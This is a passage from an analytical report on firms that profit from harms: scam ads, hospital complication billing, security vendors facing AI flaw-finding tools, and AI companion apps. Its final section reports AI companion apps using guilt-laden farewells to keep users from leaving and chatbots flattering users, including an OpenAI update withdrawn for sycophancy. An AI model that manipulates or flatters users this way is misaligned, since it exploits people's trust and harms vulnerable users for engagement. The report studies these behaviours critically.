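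A fine could reach 6% of worldwide turnover, which would be almost $10bn on Meta's 2024 revenue. That is about ten times the penalties its staff had expected and more than a year's income from the riskiest scam ads. The Commission rarely imposes the maximum, and a single fine deters less than Taiwan's charge per ad, because the total charge rises with each ad the company lets through.

Meta has changed its conduct, at least on verification. In 2024 verified advertisers supplied 55% of its ad revenue, and by the end of 2025 Stone put the share at 70%. In November 2026 Sezen Yeşil, Meta's policy director for Turkey and Azerbaijan, said the company had verified half of its advertisers, and Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026) gives its goal as 90%. Google passed 90% in 2025. Meta staff had discussed a goal of verifying every advertiser as early as November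 2024, partly "to better negotiate with lawmakers", but leaders cancelled the announcement, so the lawsuits and the Commission may have influenced the new goal.

Meta could verify 90% of its advertisers and still miss most of the fraud if it lets new accounts buy ads before checking who owns them. Swindlers are the least willing to show identification, and a 2022 analysis found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or low-quality products.

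## Do hospitals lose money when medical errors fall?

Hospitals cause some of the harm they are paid to treat. If a surgical patient develops an infection, the same hospital usually treats it and bills for the extra care. Hospitals know how to prevent many complications, though some follow faultless surgery. Whether prevention costs a hospital money depends mostly on who pays for the patient's care and whether another patient takes the bed.

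### What a complication earned in 2010

The best-known figures come from *Relationship between occurrence of surgical complications and hospital finances* (Eappen, Lane and colleagues, 2013). They cover 34,256 surgical discharges in 2010 from a non-profit group of 12 hospitals in the southern United States. In 1,820 of them (5.3%), the patient had at least one of ten major complications, such as sepsis, pneumonia or a stroke. The table shows the average contribution margin (payment minus variable costs) per patient. Medicare is the public insurance programme for people over 65, and Medicaid covers people on low incomes.

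| Who paid | Share of patients | No complication | Complication | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurer | 40% | $16,936 | $55,953 | +$39,017 |
| Medicare | 45% | $1,880 | $3,629 | +$1,749 |
| Medicaid | 4% | – | – | Lower with a complication |
| The patient | 6% | – | – | Lower with a complication |
| All patients | 100% | $7,642 | $15,726 | +$8,084 |

If the group had prevented all 1,820 complications and changed nothing else, it would have lost about $14.7m in contribution margin that year.

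The differences come from how each payer sets its price. Medicare pays a fixed sum per case that depends on the diagnosis. Flynn, Speck and colleagues explain in *The impact of complications following open colectomy on hospital finances* (2014) that Medicare has three rates for major bowel surgery: one for patients without complications or other illnesses, a higher one for patients with either, and the highest for patients with serious ones. An infection can therefore raise the payment, though not by much more than the cost of the extra care. Some other contracts pay by the day, so a longer stay brings in more money. Medicaid and uninsured patients brought in too little to cover the extra care.

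A hospital with mostly private patients therefore stands to lose the most money from safer surgery, while one that serves mainly poor patients may save money at once. The ranking of payers by margin can also differ between hospitals. In a sample of 79 chest-surgery patients, *Outcomes of Access Center Transfers for Thoracic Surgical Issues* reports an average contribution margin of $23,265 for Medicaid patients, nearly ten times the Medicare figure.

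### Fixed costs and the refilled bed

Total margin in the same study appears to show the opposite. This measure, which also subtracts a share of fixed costs such as buildings and administration, was a profit of $1,013 per patient without complications and a loss of $6,422 per patient with them. Nancy Foster of the American Hospital Association cited this loss to HealthLeaders as proof that hospitals have a financial reason to prevent complications.

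Judging by the two margins, accountants assigned about $6,600 of fixed costs to each patient without complications and $22,100 to each patient with them. Preventing one complication does not save the hospital that $22,100, because it pays for its buildings either way, so contribution margin is the better guide to next year's budget. Total margin is the better guide to the next decade's budget, because over several years a hospital that needs fewer beds can close a ward or avoid building one.

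Most later studies that found hospitals lose money on complications counted fixed costs. According to RevCycleIntelligence, this is why a study of 5,120 operations at the University of Michigan reached the opposite conclusion from Eappen and colleagues. *Impact of surgical complications on hospital costs and revenues*, which covers 74,103 Medicare claims from 2016 to 2020, estimates that hospitals made $483 per patient without complications and lost $4,693 per patient with them.

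Flynn and colleagues examined 276 bowel operations at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital and calculated what Medicare would have paid for each. On average, the hospital would have made $131 on an operation without complications and lost $12,528 on one with them. But if we subtract only the variable costs they report, the margin is higher with complications ($17,803) than without ($14,696). So their data agree with those of Eappen and colleagues when measured the same way.

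They also point out a cost that neither margin includes. Complications lengthened the average stay from 7.3 days to 15.6, so the hospital could have treated two ordinary patients in the time it took to treat one with complications. The Medicare claims show a larger gap, 3.95 days against 12.41. Suppose, then, that a complication triples the stay, so that preventing one frees the bed for two more patients. With the 2010 margins, the hospital's gain or loss would be:

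| Patient whose complication the hospital prevents | Bed stays empty | Two more Medicare patients | Two more private patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | −$39,017 | −$35,257 | −$5,145 |
| Medicare | −$1,749 | +$2,011 | +$32,123 |

A hospital makes money by preventing a Medicare patient's complication as soon as another patient with Medicare or private insurance takes the freed bed. It loses money by preventing a privately insured patient's complication, even if two more privately insured patients take the bed, because the complicated case earned 3.3 times as much as an ordinary one. The example assumes that the number of beds limits how many patients the hospital can treat. If surgeons or operating rooms are the limit, a free bed is worth less.

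Krupka, Sandberg and Weeks (2012), in *The impact on hospitals of reducing surgical complications*, concluded that a programme to reduce complications lost cash at a hospital whose surgical volume was not growing. Such a programme could make money at a growing hospital, provided the hospital also shortened the stays of patients without complications.

### What is known about motive

Nobody in this debate has produced evidence that hospitals cause complications to make money. Atul Gawande, a Harvard surgeon and co-author of the 2013 study, told NPR's *Quality Conundrum* (2013) that he had never seen a hospital try to do so. He complained that many hospitals did not invest in reducing risk as other industries do. He told HealthLeaders that some programmes cut surgical death rates by 15 to 50%, but only a minority of hospitals had them.

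Money may help explain this neglect, but the studies can't show that it does. They use billing and accounting records, which show how much a hospital earned from a complication but not why a manager turned down a safety programme. No hospital documents like Meta's internal estimates have come to light, and Gawande doubted that hospitals had known how large the margins were. A budget can still discourage safety without anyone intending it, because a manager sees the cost of a new programme at once and may later see only a fall in revenue. Gawande told Fortune (2013) that opening another operating room always makes money, while hospital chiefs have more trouble seeing the return on better care.

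Foster also argued that it would be odd for hospitals to treat patients differently according to who pays. This is a good point, since a surgical checklist protects all surgical patients, whoever pays. But managers will therefore judge the checklist by its effect on all patients together, and in the 2010 data hospitals lost money overall unless the beds filled again.

NPR identifies the hospital group as Texas Health Resources, one of whose executives was a co-author. The group also helped to pay for the research, according to Medical Xpress' *Patients with surgical complications provide greater hospital profit-margins* (2013). A company that wanted to protect its income from complications would hardly have paid to publicise it.

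### Paying for the operation instead of the complication

Medicare has tried to stop rewarding hospitals for complications. Since October 2008 it has refused to pay extra for certain conditions that patients acquire in hospital, such as some infections and injuries from falls. Flynn and colleagues' figures show how strong the incentive from such a rule could be. If Medicare had paid the same average amount for every bowel operation, a complication would have cost the hospital $9,313 in extra care with no extra payment, so preventing it would have saved the hospital money even if the freed bed stayed empty.

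The actual rule is weaker because it covers only listed conditions, and a second complication on the same bill can still move the case to a higher rate. In Eappen and colleagues' data from 2010, when the rule was already in force, complications still raised the margin on Medicare patients. In the 2016–2020 claims, Medicare patients with complications brought in $34,664, compared with $16,641 for other Medicare patients. In a 2012 paper in the New England Journal of Medicine, Lee and colleagues found that the rule had no measurable effect on the rates of two infections it covered.

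Since October 2014 Medicare has penalized the quarter of hospitals with the worst records on hospital-acquired conditions by cutting their Medicare payments by 1%. A hospital with $100m in Medicare revenue would lose $1m, which equals the extra margin on about 570 complications in Medicare patients or 26 in privately insured patients. A hospital safely outside the worst quarter gains nothing under this rule by improving further.

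Bundled payment goes further by setting one price for an operation and the care that follows it, so the hospital pays for any complication itself. Walmart has agreed fixed prices with hospitals such as the Cleveland Clinic for some of its employees' operations. In the same journal in 2019, Barnett and colleagues found that when Medicare introduced bundles for joint replacements, spending per operation fell by about 3%, mainly because fewer patients went on to nursing facilities. Complications did not change significantly.

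A fixed price can also change which patients a hospital prefers to treat. Alexander (2020), in *How do Doctors Respond to Incentives?*, studied a programme in which hospitals paid doctors bonuses for reducing the cost of treating Medicare patients. Doctors sent healthier patients to the participating hospitals and became more likely to admit patients who could earn them a large bonus. They did not reduce costs among patients in similar health. A bundle needs to pay more for riskier patients, because otherwise hospitals can reduce complications most easily by avoiding those patients.

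Krupka and colleagues suggest that hospitals with little growth ask insurers to share the savings from fewer complications. There should always be room for such a deal, because an insurer's payment covers both the hospital's margin and the cost of the extra care. When a complication doesn't happen, the insurer could replace all of the lost margin and still save money. The obstacle is that a hospital has many insurers, and each can leave the others to pay.

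### Which AI do hospitals buy?

For hospitals, safer AI means tools that prevent existing harms, such as warnings that a patient is developing sepsis. Their value to the hospital depends on the payment rules. Suppose a warning system costs $2.5m and prevents 100 surgical complications a year. At the average 2010 margin, the hospital would lose $808,000 a year on top of that cost if the freed beds stayed empty. If every payer paid a fixed price and each complication cost $9,313 in extra care, the hospital would save $931,000 a year and recover the system's cost in under three years, ignoring running costs. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* (2026) uses the same argument to support paying for medical AI through bundles.

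Hospitals buy warning tools anyway. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals and found that 70% used AI to predict risks for inpatients. The most common use, at 73%, was writing notes from a recording of the doctor's conversation with the patient. AI helped to interpret medical images at 55% of hospitals, simplified billing at 53% and suggested billing codes at 45%.

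These figures are evidence against the idea that hospitals avoid AI that would prevent harm they profit from, but they aren't conclusive. Predictive tools have been on sale for much longer, often from the company that supplies the hospital's records system, and a hospital can own a warning tool whose alerts nobody follows. Administrative uses such as billing and scheduling also grew fastest between 2023 and 2024.

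How a hospital is paid only weakly predicts whether it uses predictive AI. Richwine and colleagues counted hospitals as taking part in value-based care if they belonged to at least one programme that ties payment to cost or quality. These hospitals were about 6 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI than similar hospitals outside such programmes. Hospitals in a chain were 24 points more likely to use it than similar independent hospitals, and hospitals using Epic, the market-leading records system, were 21 points more likely than similar hospitals that did not.

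*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 47% of hospitals with no alternative payment arrangements used generative AI or planned to within a year, compared with 81% of those with four. After adjustment for size, records system and other differences, each arrangement added only 2.6 percentage points, so four arrangements account for about 10 points of the 34-point gap. Most of this AI probably writes notes and messages, so the result is weak evidence about tools that prevent harm.

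Access to money may affect whether hospitals adopt AI more than the way they earn it. Friebel, Arnold and colleagues (2026), in *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals*, found that 32% of non-profit hospitals and 33% of private equity-owned hospitals had fully integrated AI in 2024, compared with 9% of other for-profit hospitals. However, only a quarter of those other for-profit hospitals answered the survey, and the gap was no longer statistically clear when the analysis allowed for hospitals in the same chain making the same choices.

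None of these surveys asked how much of a hospital's income came from private insurers that pay extra for complications, so they can't test whether that income makes hospitals slower to buy preventive AI. It is also unclear how much harm the tools prevent. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) cites a comparison of hospital quality measures from 2022 to 2025. Hospitals that used AI had favourable trends in pneumonia deaths and hospital-acquired conditions but unfavourable trends in readmissions and sepsis treatment, and the comparison can't show that AI caused either.

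### Billing more for the same patient

AI can also raise a hospital's income from complications without changing how many occur. In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of health insurers, estimated that more complex hospital billing had added $942m to its members' costs by the end of 2025, and it blamed AI coding tools. *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) contrasts this estimate with hospitals' view that insurers are winning. About 70% of the $942m came from secondary diagnoses, which are conditions recorded in addition to the main reason for treatment, according to *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). One example was anaemia after major bowel surgery, which software can detect from a single blood test.

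The insurers found no matching change in treatment and concluded that hospitals were recording more illness without treating more of it. That is plausible, but treatment would also stay the same if a hospital had already been treating anaemia without billing for it. The $942m measures the rise in recorded complexity, and hospitals could have achieved some of that rise with more human coders. The hospital association replied that the analysis lacked context. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs* that the companies selling the tools blame the billing system itself. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but they have a point, because the payment scheme rewards extra diagnoses.

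Better coding raises what a hospital is paid for a complication, so a hospital that prevents one now gives up more income. According to *Policy brief* (2025), which discusses AI note-writing, insurers could respond by auditing more claims, using software to lower the billed codes, or cutting base rates. Cutting base rates would also reduce payments to careful hospitals, and complicated cases would still pay more than simple ones. Rejecting doubtful secondary diagnoses is better targeted, but if the insurer's software also rejects genuine ones, the hospitals with the sickest patients will lose the most.

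## Do security companies lose when AI finds and fixes software flaws?

In 2006 Microsoft made the core of Windows harder to tamper with, and Symantec and McAfee, two of the largest companies selling protection for Windows, objected. They made money protecting customers from viruses and other malicious software, so a safer Windows could reduce their sales. But Microsoft had also begun to sell security software, which gave its rivals a reason to complain that had nothing to do with how safe Windows was. AI models can now find and repair software flaws, so today's security companies also face a possible fall in harm and a powerful new competitor. In this section, safer AI means AI that prevents an existing harm, the damage that attackers do through software flaws.

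### Microsoft's lock on Windows

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls a computer's most basic functions. Security products used to modify the Windows kernel while it was running so that they could watch other programs and stop malicious ones. Malicious programs modified it too. PatchGuard, which Microsoft built into the 64-bit versions of Windows, blocks such changes no matter who makes them. A Microsoft manager said in CRN's *McAfee, Symantec Hit Back Against Changes To Windows*, "Either everybody has access to the kernel, or nobody does."

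Microsoft's lock on the Windows kernel dated from May 2005 (Cherry, 2007, *Draft Kernel Patch Protection API Published*), but few people used the 64-bit versions of Windows that had it, and few security vendors complained. They objected publicly once Vista, the next mass-market Windows, was nearly ready. Microsoft left the lock out of the 32-bit version of Vista, so the vendors stood to lose little at first but a great deal once 64-bit computers became normal.

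According to eWeek's *Microsoft Meeting with Security ISVs over Vista Kernel*, the security companies said PatchGuard would stop their intrusion detection and behaviour monitoring from working properly. They also said Microsoft was shutting them out just as it entered the $4 billion market for desktop security software with its OneCare service. Vista's opening screen invited users to buy OneCare, and even Trend Micro, a security company allied with Microsoft, objected to that screen. Virus Bulletin's *McAfee joins Vista battle* (2006) reports that Symantec lobbied the EU and McAfee bought a full-page advertisement in the Financial Times.

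Microsoft had the better case on the kernel lock itself. Seltzer (2006) pointed out in *Security, Hypocrisy and the Kernel Patching Spat* that OneCare had no more freedom to modify the kernel than its rivals did, and that vendors could still install approved drivers that inspected files and network traffic. He accused McAfee of preferring a weaker Windows because customers would then need more McAfee products. In *Windows Vista Kernel Mode Security*, Symantec's own researchers found weaknesses in the new protections but credited them with a "dramatic reduction" in the system's exposure to attack.

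The competition argument was sound for a different reason. Microsoft would decide what its rivals could see of the kernel and when, so it could later favour its own product even if it had not yet done so. Symantec proposed letting certified vendors past the lock, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Caves on Vista Security*. A company that simply wanted Windows to stay unsafe would be unlikely to ask for this, since the lock would still have kept malicious programs out. But Symantec could have obtained a certificate more easily than a small newcomer, and attackers can try to misuse any approved way round a lock.

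In October 2006 Microsoft kept the lock but promised programming interfaces that would let outside security products get information from the kernel. It made the changes to satisfy the European Commission and South Korea, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *McAfee Claims Foul on Vista Security Code* (2006). An analyst at the research firm Gartner called them "acceptable compromises" in CRN's *Microsoft Opening Up Vista Kernel To Security Vendors*. Vendors had to wait until December, after Microsoft had finished Vista, for a draft of the interfaces, and Microsoft planned the final version for a later service pack.

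Regulators got a better result than either side had offered, because Windows stayed locked and Microsoft's competitors kept a supported way to do their work. The title insurers described earlier also resisted by going to public officials, but they were trying to stop a scheme altogether, while Symantec and McAfee got a change to how the technology worked.

### The outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, which sells software that monitors business computers for signs of attack, sent its customers a faulty update. Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. PatchGuard could not prevent this because CrowdStrike's product did not modify the kernel but ran alongside it as an approved driver with the same privileges. Windows can close an ordinary program that fails and keep running, but a failure in this kind of driver stops the whole computer.

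The crash reopened the argument of 2006. A Microsoft spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that the company could not wall off its system as Apple does, because in 2009 it had promised the European Commission to give security vendors the same access as its own products. But that promise would not stop Microsoft from moving all security products, including its own, out of the kernel. Microsoft then began doing roughly that. It met security companies in September 2024, and in June 2025 it announced that a group of them, including CrowdStrike, would test a way of running their products outside the kernel. The vendors therefore had some say in the design from the start, unlike in 2006.

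The outage cost CrowdStrike little. For the three months to April 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) reported $18.1m of related costs after insurance, or 1.3% of that quarter's revenue, down from nearly $40m a year earlier. Those sums exclude what customers lost when their computers stopped. Revenue grew by 26% over the same year, so most customers evidently stayed. Their decision may be a fair judgement of the product, but it also means that CrowdStrike bore only a small part of the harm it had caused.

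### A scanner and a sell-off

On 20 February 2026 Anthropic released a limited preview of Claude Code Security, a tool that looks for vulnerabilities in a company's source code. Older scanners compare code with a list of known faulty patterns. Claude Code Security works out how the parts of a program interact and how data moves through them, rechecks each suspected flaw to weed out false alarms, and proposes a repair for a person to approve. It can't detect problems that arise after the software is installed, such as a badly configured server or a stolen password, according to *AI-Driven Code Analysis* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

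Security shares fell that day and again on the next trading day. The table shows the first-day falls from the opening price, as reported in Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity*, and the second-day falls reported by CSIS. A dash means the source gives no figure.

| Company | What it mainly sells | Fall on 20 February | Fall on 23 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog | Storage and control of software components | 24.6% | – |
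| GitLab | A platform for writing and managing code | 8.7% | – |
| Okta | Logins and identity checks | 8.3% | About 6% |
| CrowdStrike | Protection for computers in use | 7.3% | About 11% |
| Cloudflare | Network services and protection | 7.1% | – |
| Zscaler | Secure network access | 4.3% | About 11% |
| Palo Alto Networks | Firewalls and a broad security platform | 1.1% | About 3% |

Both Forrester and CSIS thought investors had confused two kinds of business. Code scanners compete directly with Claude Code Security, but CrowdStrike's product looks for intruders on running machines, and companies need that no matter how carefully someone has checked the code. CSIS named Veracode, Checkmarx, Snyk and Black Duck as the firms in real danger. None of the four is publicly traded, so investors who feared for code scanning could sell only shares in related security companies.

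OpenAI had released a similar tool about four months earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026), and Google had one too. Forrester argued that the real threat was the way Anthropic sold its tool. Businesses that already pay for Claude get the scanner as part of their subscription, so it only has to be good enough that paying separately for a specialist's product seems unnecessary. Symantec had feared much the same kind of competition from Microsoft.

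Later events only partly supported the analysts' distinction. Forrester had called the fall in JFrog's share price the clearest signal, because AI agents now threatened what the company sold. But Globes' *JFrog stock jumps to new record after Q3 results* (2026) reports that JFrog's shares rose from $37.75 at the close on 20 February to a record $101 by 6 November, and that its quarterly revenue grew by 31%. Its chief executive said that AI agents write code faster than developers can test it, and that companies have to store and secure all of it.

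Snyk did worse. It announced 90 redundancies in June, which Globes' *Snyk to lay off 90 employees* linked to the arrival of Anthropic's scanner, and it had cut more than 200 jobs by October, according to Tech.eu's *Snyk laid off over 200 employees, revenues top $300M* (2026). The scanner probably worsened trouble that had begun earlier. *Snyk at $326M ARR growing 7% YoY* (Asplund, 2026) estimated that Snyk's subscription revenue was already growing by only 7% a year in February, as larger companies bundled code scanning into their own platforms. AI coding assistants had even helped Snyk for a time, because companies that used them wanted to check the code they produced.

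### Why CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks joined

Fortune (2026) reported that shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and five other security companies fell by 5 to 11% in March, when the existence of a stronger Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, became public by accident. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos Preview generally, but would give it to selected organisations so that they could repair important software before attackers got similar tools. The launch partners of this programme, Project Glasswing, included CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft, Google and Apple. More than 40 other organisations also received access.

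Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. That result is bad for companies that sell automated tests, but CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell many other products.

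The security companies had little to gain from resisting. In this report's formula, q, the chance of obtaining a delay by campaigning, was close to zero, because Anthropic could sell directly to software developers and OpenAI had a rival tool. The phone carriers were able to keep a kill switch off Samsung's phones, but no security company controls what a programmer installs. A firm that stayed out of Glasswing would have left the head start to its competitors.

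They could also earn a good deal by joining. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), CrowdStrike described a "division of labor" in which Anthropic builds the model and CrowdStrike controls what AI agents do inside a customer's network. Palo Alto Networks turned its early access into a product within weeks. The company's *A New Era of Security* (2026) says that three weeks of analysis with the new models matched a year of manual testing, warns that attackers will soon have them, and introduces a paid service called Frontier AI Defense. CrowdStrike began selling a similar service as a 12-month renewable subscription. In the formula's terms, the income from the substitute (N) had overtaken the income at risk.

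CrowdStrike also used regulation as a selling point. In an April post, it told customers that the next phase of the EU's AI Act, including cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, would apply from 2 August 2026, and that its platform would help them comply. The EU then postponed those requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A security vendor loses some sales when a government delays a rule like this, so it has a reason to support such rules whether or not they work.

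Investors' first reactions to the companies joining Glasswing were mixed. CrowdStrike's shares rose 6.2% on the day of the announcement and Palo Alto Networks' rose 4.9%, according to Parameter (2026), but two days later they fell 7.5% and 3.9%, as CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reported. Analysts at JPMorganChase, itself a Glasswing partner, kept recommending both stocks because they expected AI to raise spending on security, according to Ananthu (2026), in *Why JPMorgan sees further upside in Palo Alto and CrowdStrike stocks*.

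Anthropic has a commercial interest too. It says that models like Mythos could make cyberattacks more frequent and more destructive, and it sells defenders access to Mythos. It committed up to $100m in free use, after which participants pay. The warning is still credible, because the flaws were real and the programmers who maintain the affected software have fixed the ones Anthropic described publicly.

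### More attacks, or more fear of them?

George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, called AI the biggest source of demand for security since companies moved to the cloud, according to IT Brief New Zealand. On this view, AI that finds flaws can't shrink the industry, because attackers use it too. Results later in the year appear to support this.

| Company | Value on 20 February | Value in November | Latest quarterly revenue growth |
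|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog | $37.75 a share | $101 a share | 31% |
| Palo Alto Networks | $148.70 a share | $337.16 a share | 39% |
| CrowdStrike | About $98bn in total | About $235bn in total | 28% |

Palo Alto Networks' November figure is a 15-day average from secwatch.observer's *Palo Alto Networks Q1 FY27 revenue $3.44B (+39%), raises FY27 guide* (2026). CrowdStrike split each share into four in July, so its total value is a better comparison than its share price.

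These figures need some discounting. Palo Alto Networks had recently bought another security company, CyberArk, so part of its growth came from the purchase. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palo Alto Networks Q1 2027* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive credited an "unprecedented threat environment", but he would probably say so in any good quarter. At CrowdStrike, new subscriptions added 58% more yearly revenue in the third quarter than a year before, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) attributes to customers moving more of their security to one supplier. CrowdStrike's product for controlling AI agents passed $100m in yearly subscriptions, less than 2% of the company's total.

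The gains also went mostly to large firms. In May the sector's main share fund had its best month since it began in 2019, but Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that more than a third of its 30 companies were still down on the year. Zscaler and Rapid7 were among the three worst, which had lost between 36 and 46%. In February, CSIS had said that Zscaler faced no additional exposure and that Rapid7 would probably grow. Zscaler's problem was mostly competition. Analysts said it lacked a product for AI agents and that bigger competitors were including what it sold in bundles. In November CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler. Forrester's prediction that money would move between firms without the market shrinking has held up better than most.

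None of this shows that attacks have become more harmful. CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks in a year by adversaries who use AI, but many of them may have carried out similar attacks without it before. Checkmarx's *Fears of Advanced AI Attacks Haven't Materialized, but There's Still a Threat* (October 2026) reviewed incident data from Mandiant, Verizon and Microsoft and found that breaches still came from familiar causes such as known flaws and stolen credentials. It found that AI had made attackers faster without changing the overall pattern of attacks. Checkmarx sells code scanning, so it would normally gain from alarm, although alarm about AI may also send its customers to Anthropic. Customers clearly bought more protection in 2026, perhaps because they expected worse attacks, and vendors earn the same from those sales whether or not the attacks get worse.

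Finding flaws faster can also raise demand for a while, even if attackers do nothing new. Suppose a company's software contains 10,000 undiscovered flaws. An AI scanner finds 1,000 a month, but the company's engineers can repair only 400. After ten months the scanner has found them all, and the engineers need another 15 months to repair the remaining 6,000. During those two years the company has many known weaknesses and good reason to pay for software that watches for intruders and advice on what to repair first. After that it should need less of both, unless it is adding new flaws as quickly as it removes old ones. JFrog's chief executive thinks AI agents are doing something like this. If AI learns to repair flaws as fast as it finds them, the backlog won't build up.

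The vendors' income rose in a year when software repairs had hardly begun, so their enthusiasm for Glasswing is poor evidence of how they would treat a tool that made breaches rare.

### Lobbying, and who gets the strongest models

Symantec and McAfee fought Microsoft in newspapers and in regulators' offices, so their resistance is easy to document. There is no comparable evidence of a security company lobbying in 2026 against AI tools that find flaws. Forrester, CSIS and the financial press were writing about products and share prices, so they could have missed private lobbying. In public, the vendors cooperated. Even Snyk, which had more to lose than CrowdStrike, announced in May that it had built Claude into its own product. In that announcement, an Anthropic security official said that "detection was never the bottleneck", although detection was Snyk's business.

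The vendors may also have had less need for a law. In 2006 a regulator had to order, or at least press, Microsoft to share access. In 2026 the AI developers decided who could use their strongest security models, and the large vendors were among the first they chose. Palo Alto Networks' chief executive, Nikesh Arora, praised Anthropic for "prioritizing defensive access". The policy is reasonable for a model that can also help attackers, and it was worth money to his company. CrowdStrike told investors that it was the only security company to be a launch partner in both Anthropic's programme and OpenAI's equivalent, an advantage smaller competitors could not advertise.

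The advantage has been shrinking. In April the restrictions prevented even CrowdStrike from using Mythos in its wider programme for customers, according to CRN's *How CrowdStrike Is Helping The Industry To Withstand AI-Driven Vulnerability Deluge*. By August Palo Alto Networks was selling a service built on Mythos 5, according to its *Unit 42 Defends Organizations Against Next-Gen Frontier AI Risks* (2026). In October Anthropic opened three tiers of access to any security professional who qualifies. Palo Alto Networks has also agreed to buy Applied Compute, which adapts openly available models, for $4.5 billion in shares. The acquisition would make it less dependent on what Anthropic or OpenAI allows.

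A government that licenses such models will have to define who counts as a defender. Established vendors would have a reason to ask for strict conditions, as Symantec did with its certificates, and could make a good case for them on safety grounds. American lobbyists must report every quarter which bills and agencies they have worked on, so their reports should show fairly early whether vendors are asking for strict conditions.

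## Who earns money from the failures of AI itself?

While security companies earn money from what attackers do with software, other firms earn money from harms that AI systems cause to their users or to strangers in uploaded photographs. In this section, safer AI means AI that causes fewer of these harms, such as a chatbot that doesn't reinforce a user's delusion or an image generator that refuses to make fake nude images of real people. Safer AI could reduce the income of firms paid by use, app stores that take a commission on abusive apps, and firms that sell remedies for AI's failures.

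### What flattery is worth

Replika, Character.AI and similar apps offer an artificial friend or partner. They earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and sometimes advertising, so longer use generally brings in more revenue. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied 1,200 farewells to the most popular of these apps. The apps answered 37% of the farewells with a message designed to keep the user from leaving, such as a guilt appeal or a hint that the app had one more thing to say. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

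People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The same replies made them more inclined to quit the app, criticise it to others and consider the company legally liable. An app that sells advertising may therefore gain minutes of use now but lose customers later. The study counted replies, which can't show what the companies intended, since a model trained on human conversation might produce a clingy goodbye without anyone asking for it.

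General assistants have a milder version of the problem, called sycophancy. They flatter users and agree with them more than the facts warrant. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than human advisers did. They then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a more candid model. Those who talked to the flattering model were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher and were more willing to use it again.

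In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging. The agreeable one was chosen by 54.6% when they were asked which they would continue with. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it keeps people coming back.

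Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found limits to companies' incentive to build flattering models. Their 1,500 participants made decisions about things like investments and sharing money, some with help from an ordinary model and some with help from one told to flatter more. People found the more flattering model less useful and less enjoyable and, on weaker evidence, were less willing to use it again. Among 102 other models from 17 companies, flattery showed no upward trend over time.

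These results may be compatible. The flattering model in Cheng and colleagues' experiment agreed with users about as often as commercial models do, and people preferred it to a blunter one. Conlon and Schwardmann started at the commercial level and increased the flattery from there. Users may like roughly the amount of flattery they already get. The topics also differed, though, and people probably want more comfort in a quarrel than in a forecasting task.

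If so, a small cut in flattery should barely reduce use. Suppose use falls with the square of the distance from the level of flattery users like best, and removing all flattery would lose 20% of use. Cutting flattery by a tenth would then lose 0.2%, and halving it would lose 5%. A developer would have hardly any commercial reason to refuse the first cuts, though it would have one to refuse the last.

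For most people the harm also looks modest. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, ordinary AI advice brought people who started with opposite leanings closer together, even though it flattered both sides. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, participants who used an agreeable chatbot for three weeks rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those who used a neutral one. The most serious allegations concern a small number of vulnerable users, and average results like these are weak evidence about them.

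### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI was choosing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It tested the final candidates on samples of users, who preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH pushed too hard to prolong conversations and gave too much praise. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April and withdrew it two days later, after users ridiculed its flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructs the episode from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

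*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI said it had trained too heavily on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals that had kept flattery in check. This describes a training mistake, not a plan to hook people. But before the release, the company had both the user return rates and a warning from its own staff, and it chose to follow the return rates.

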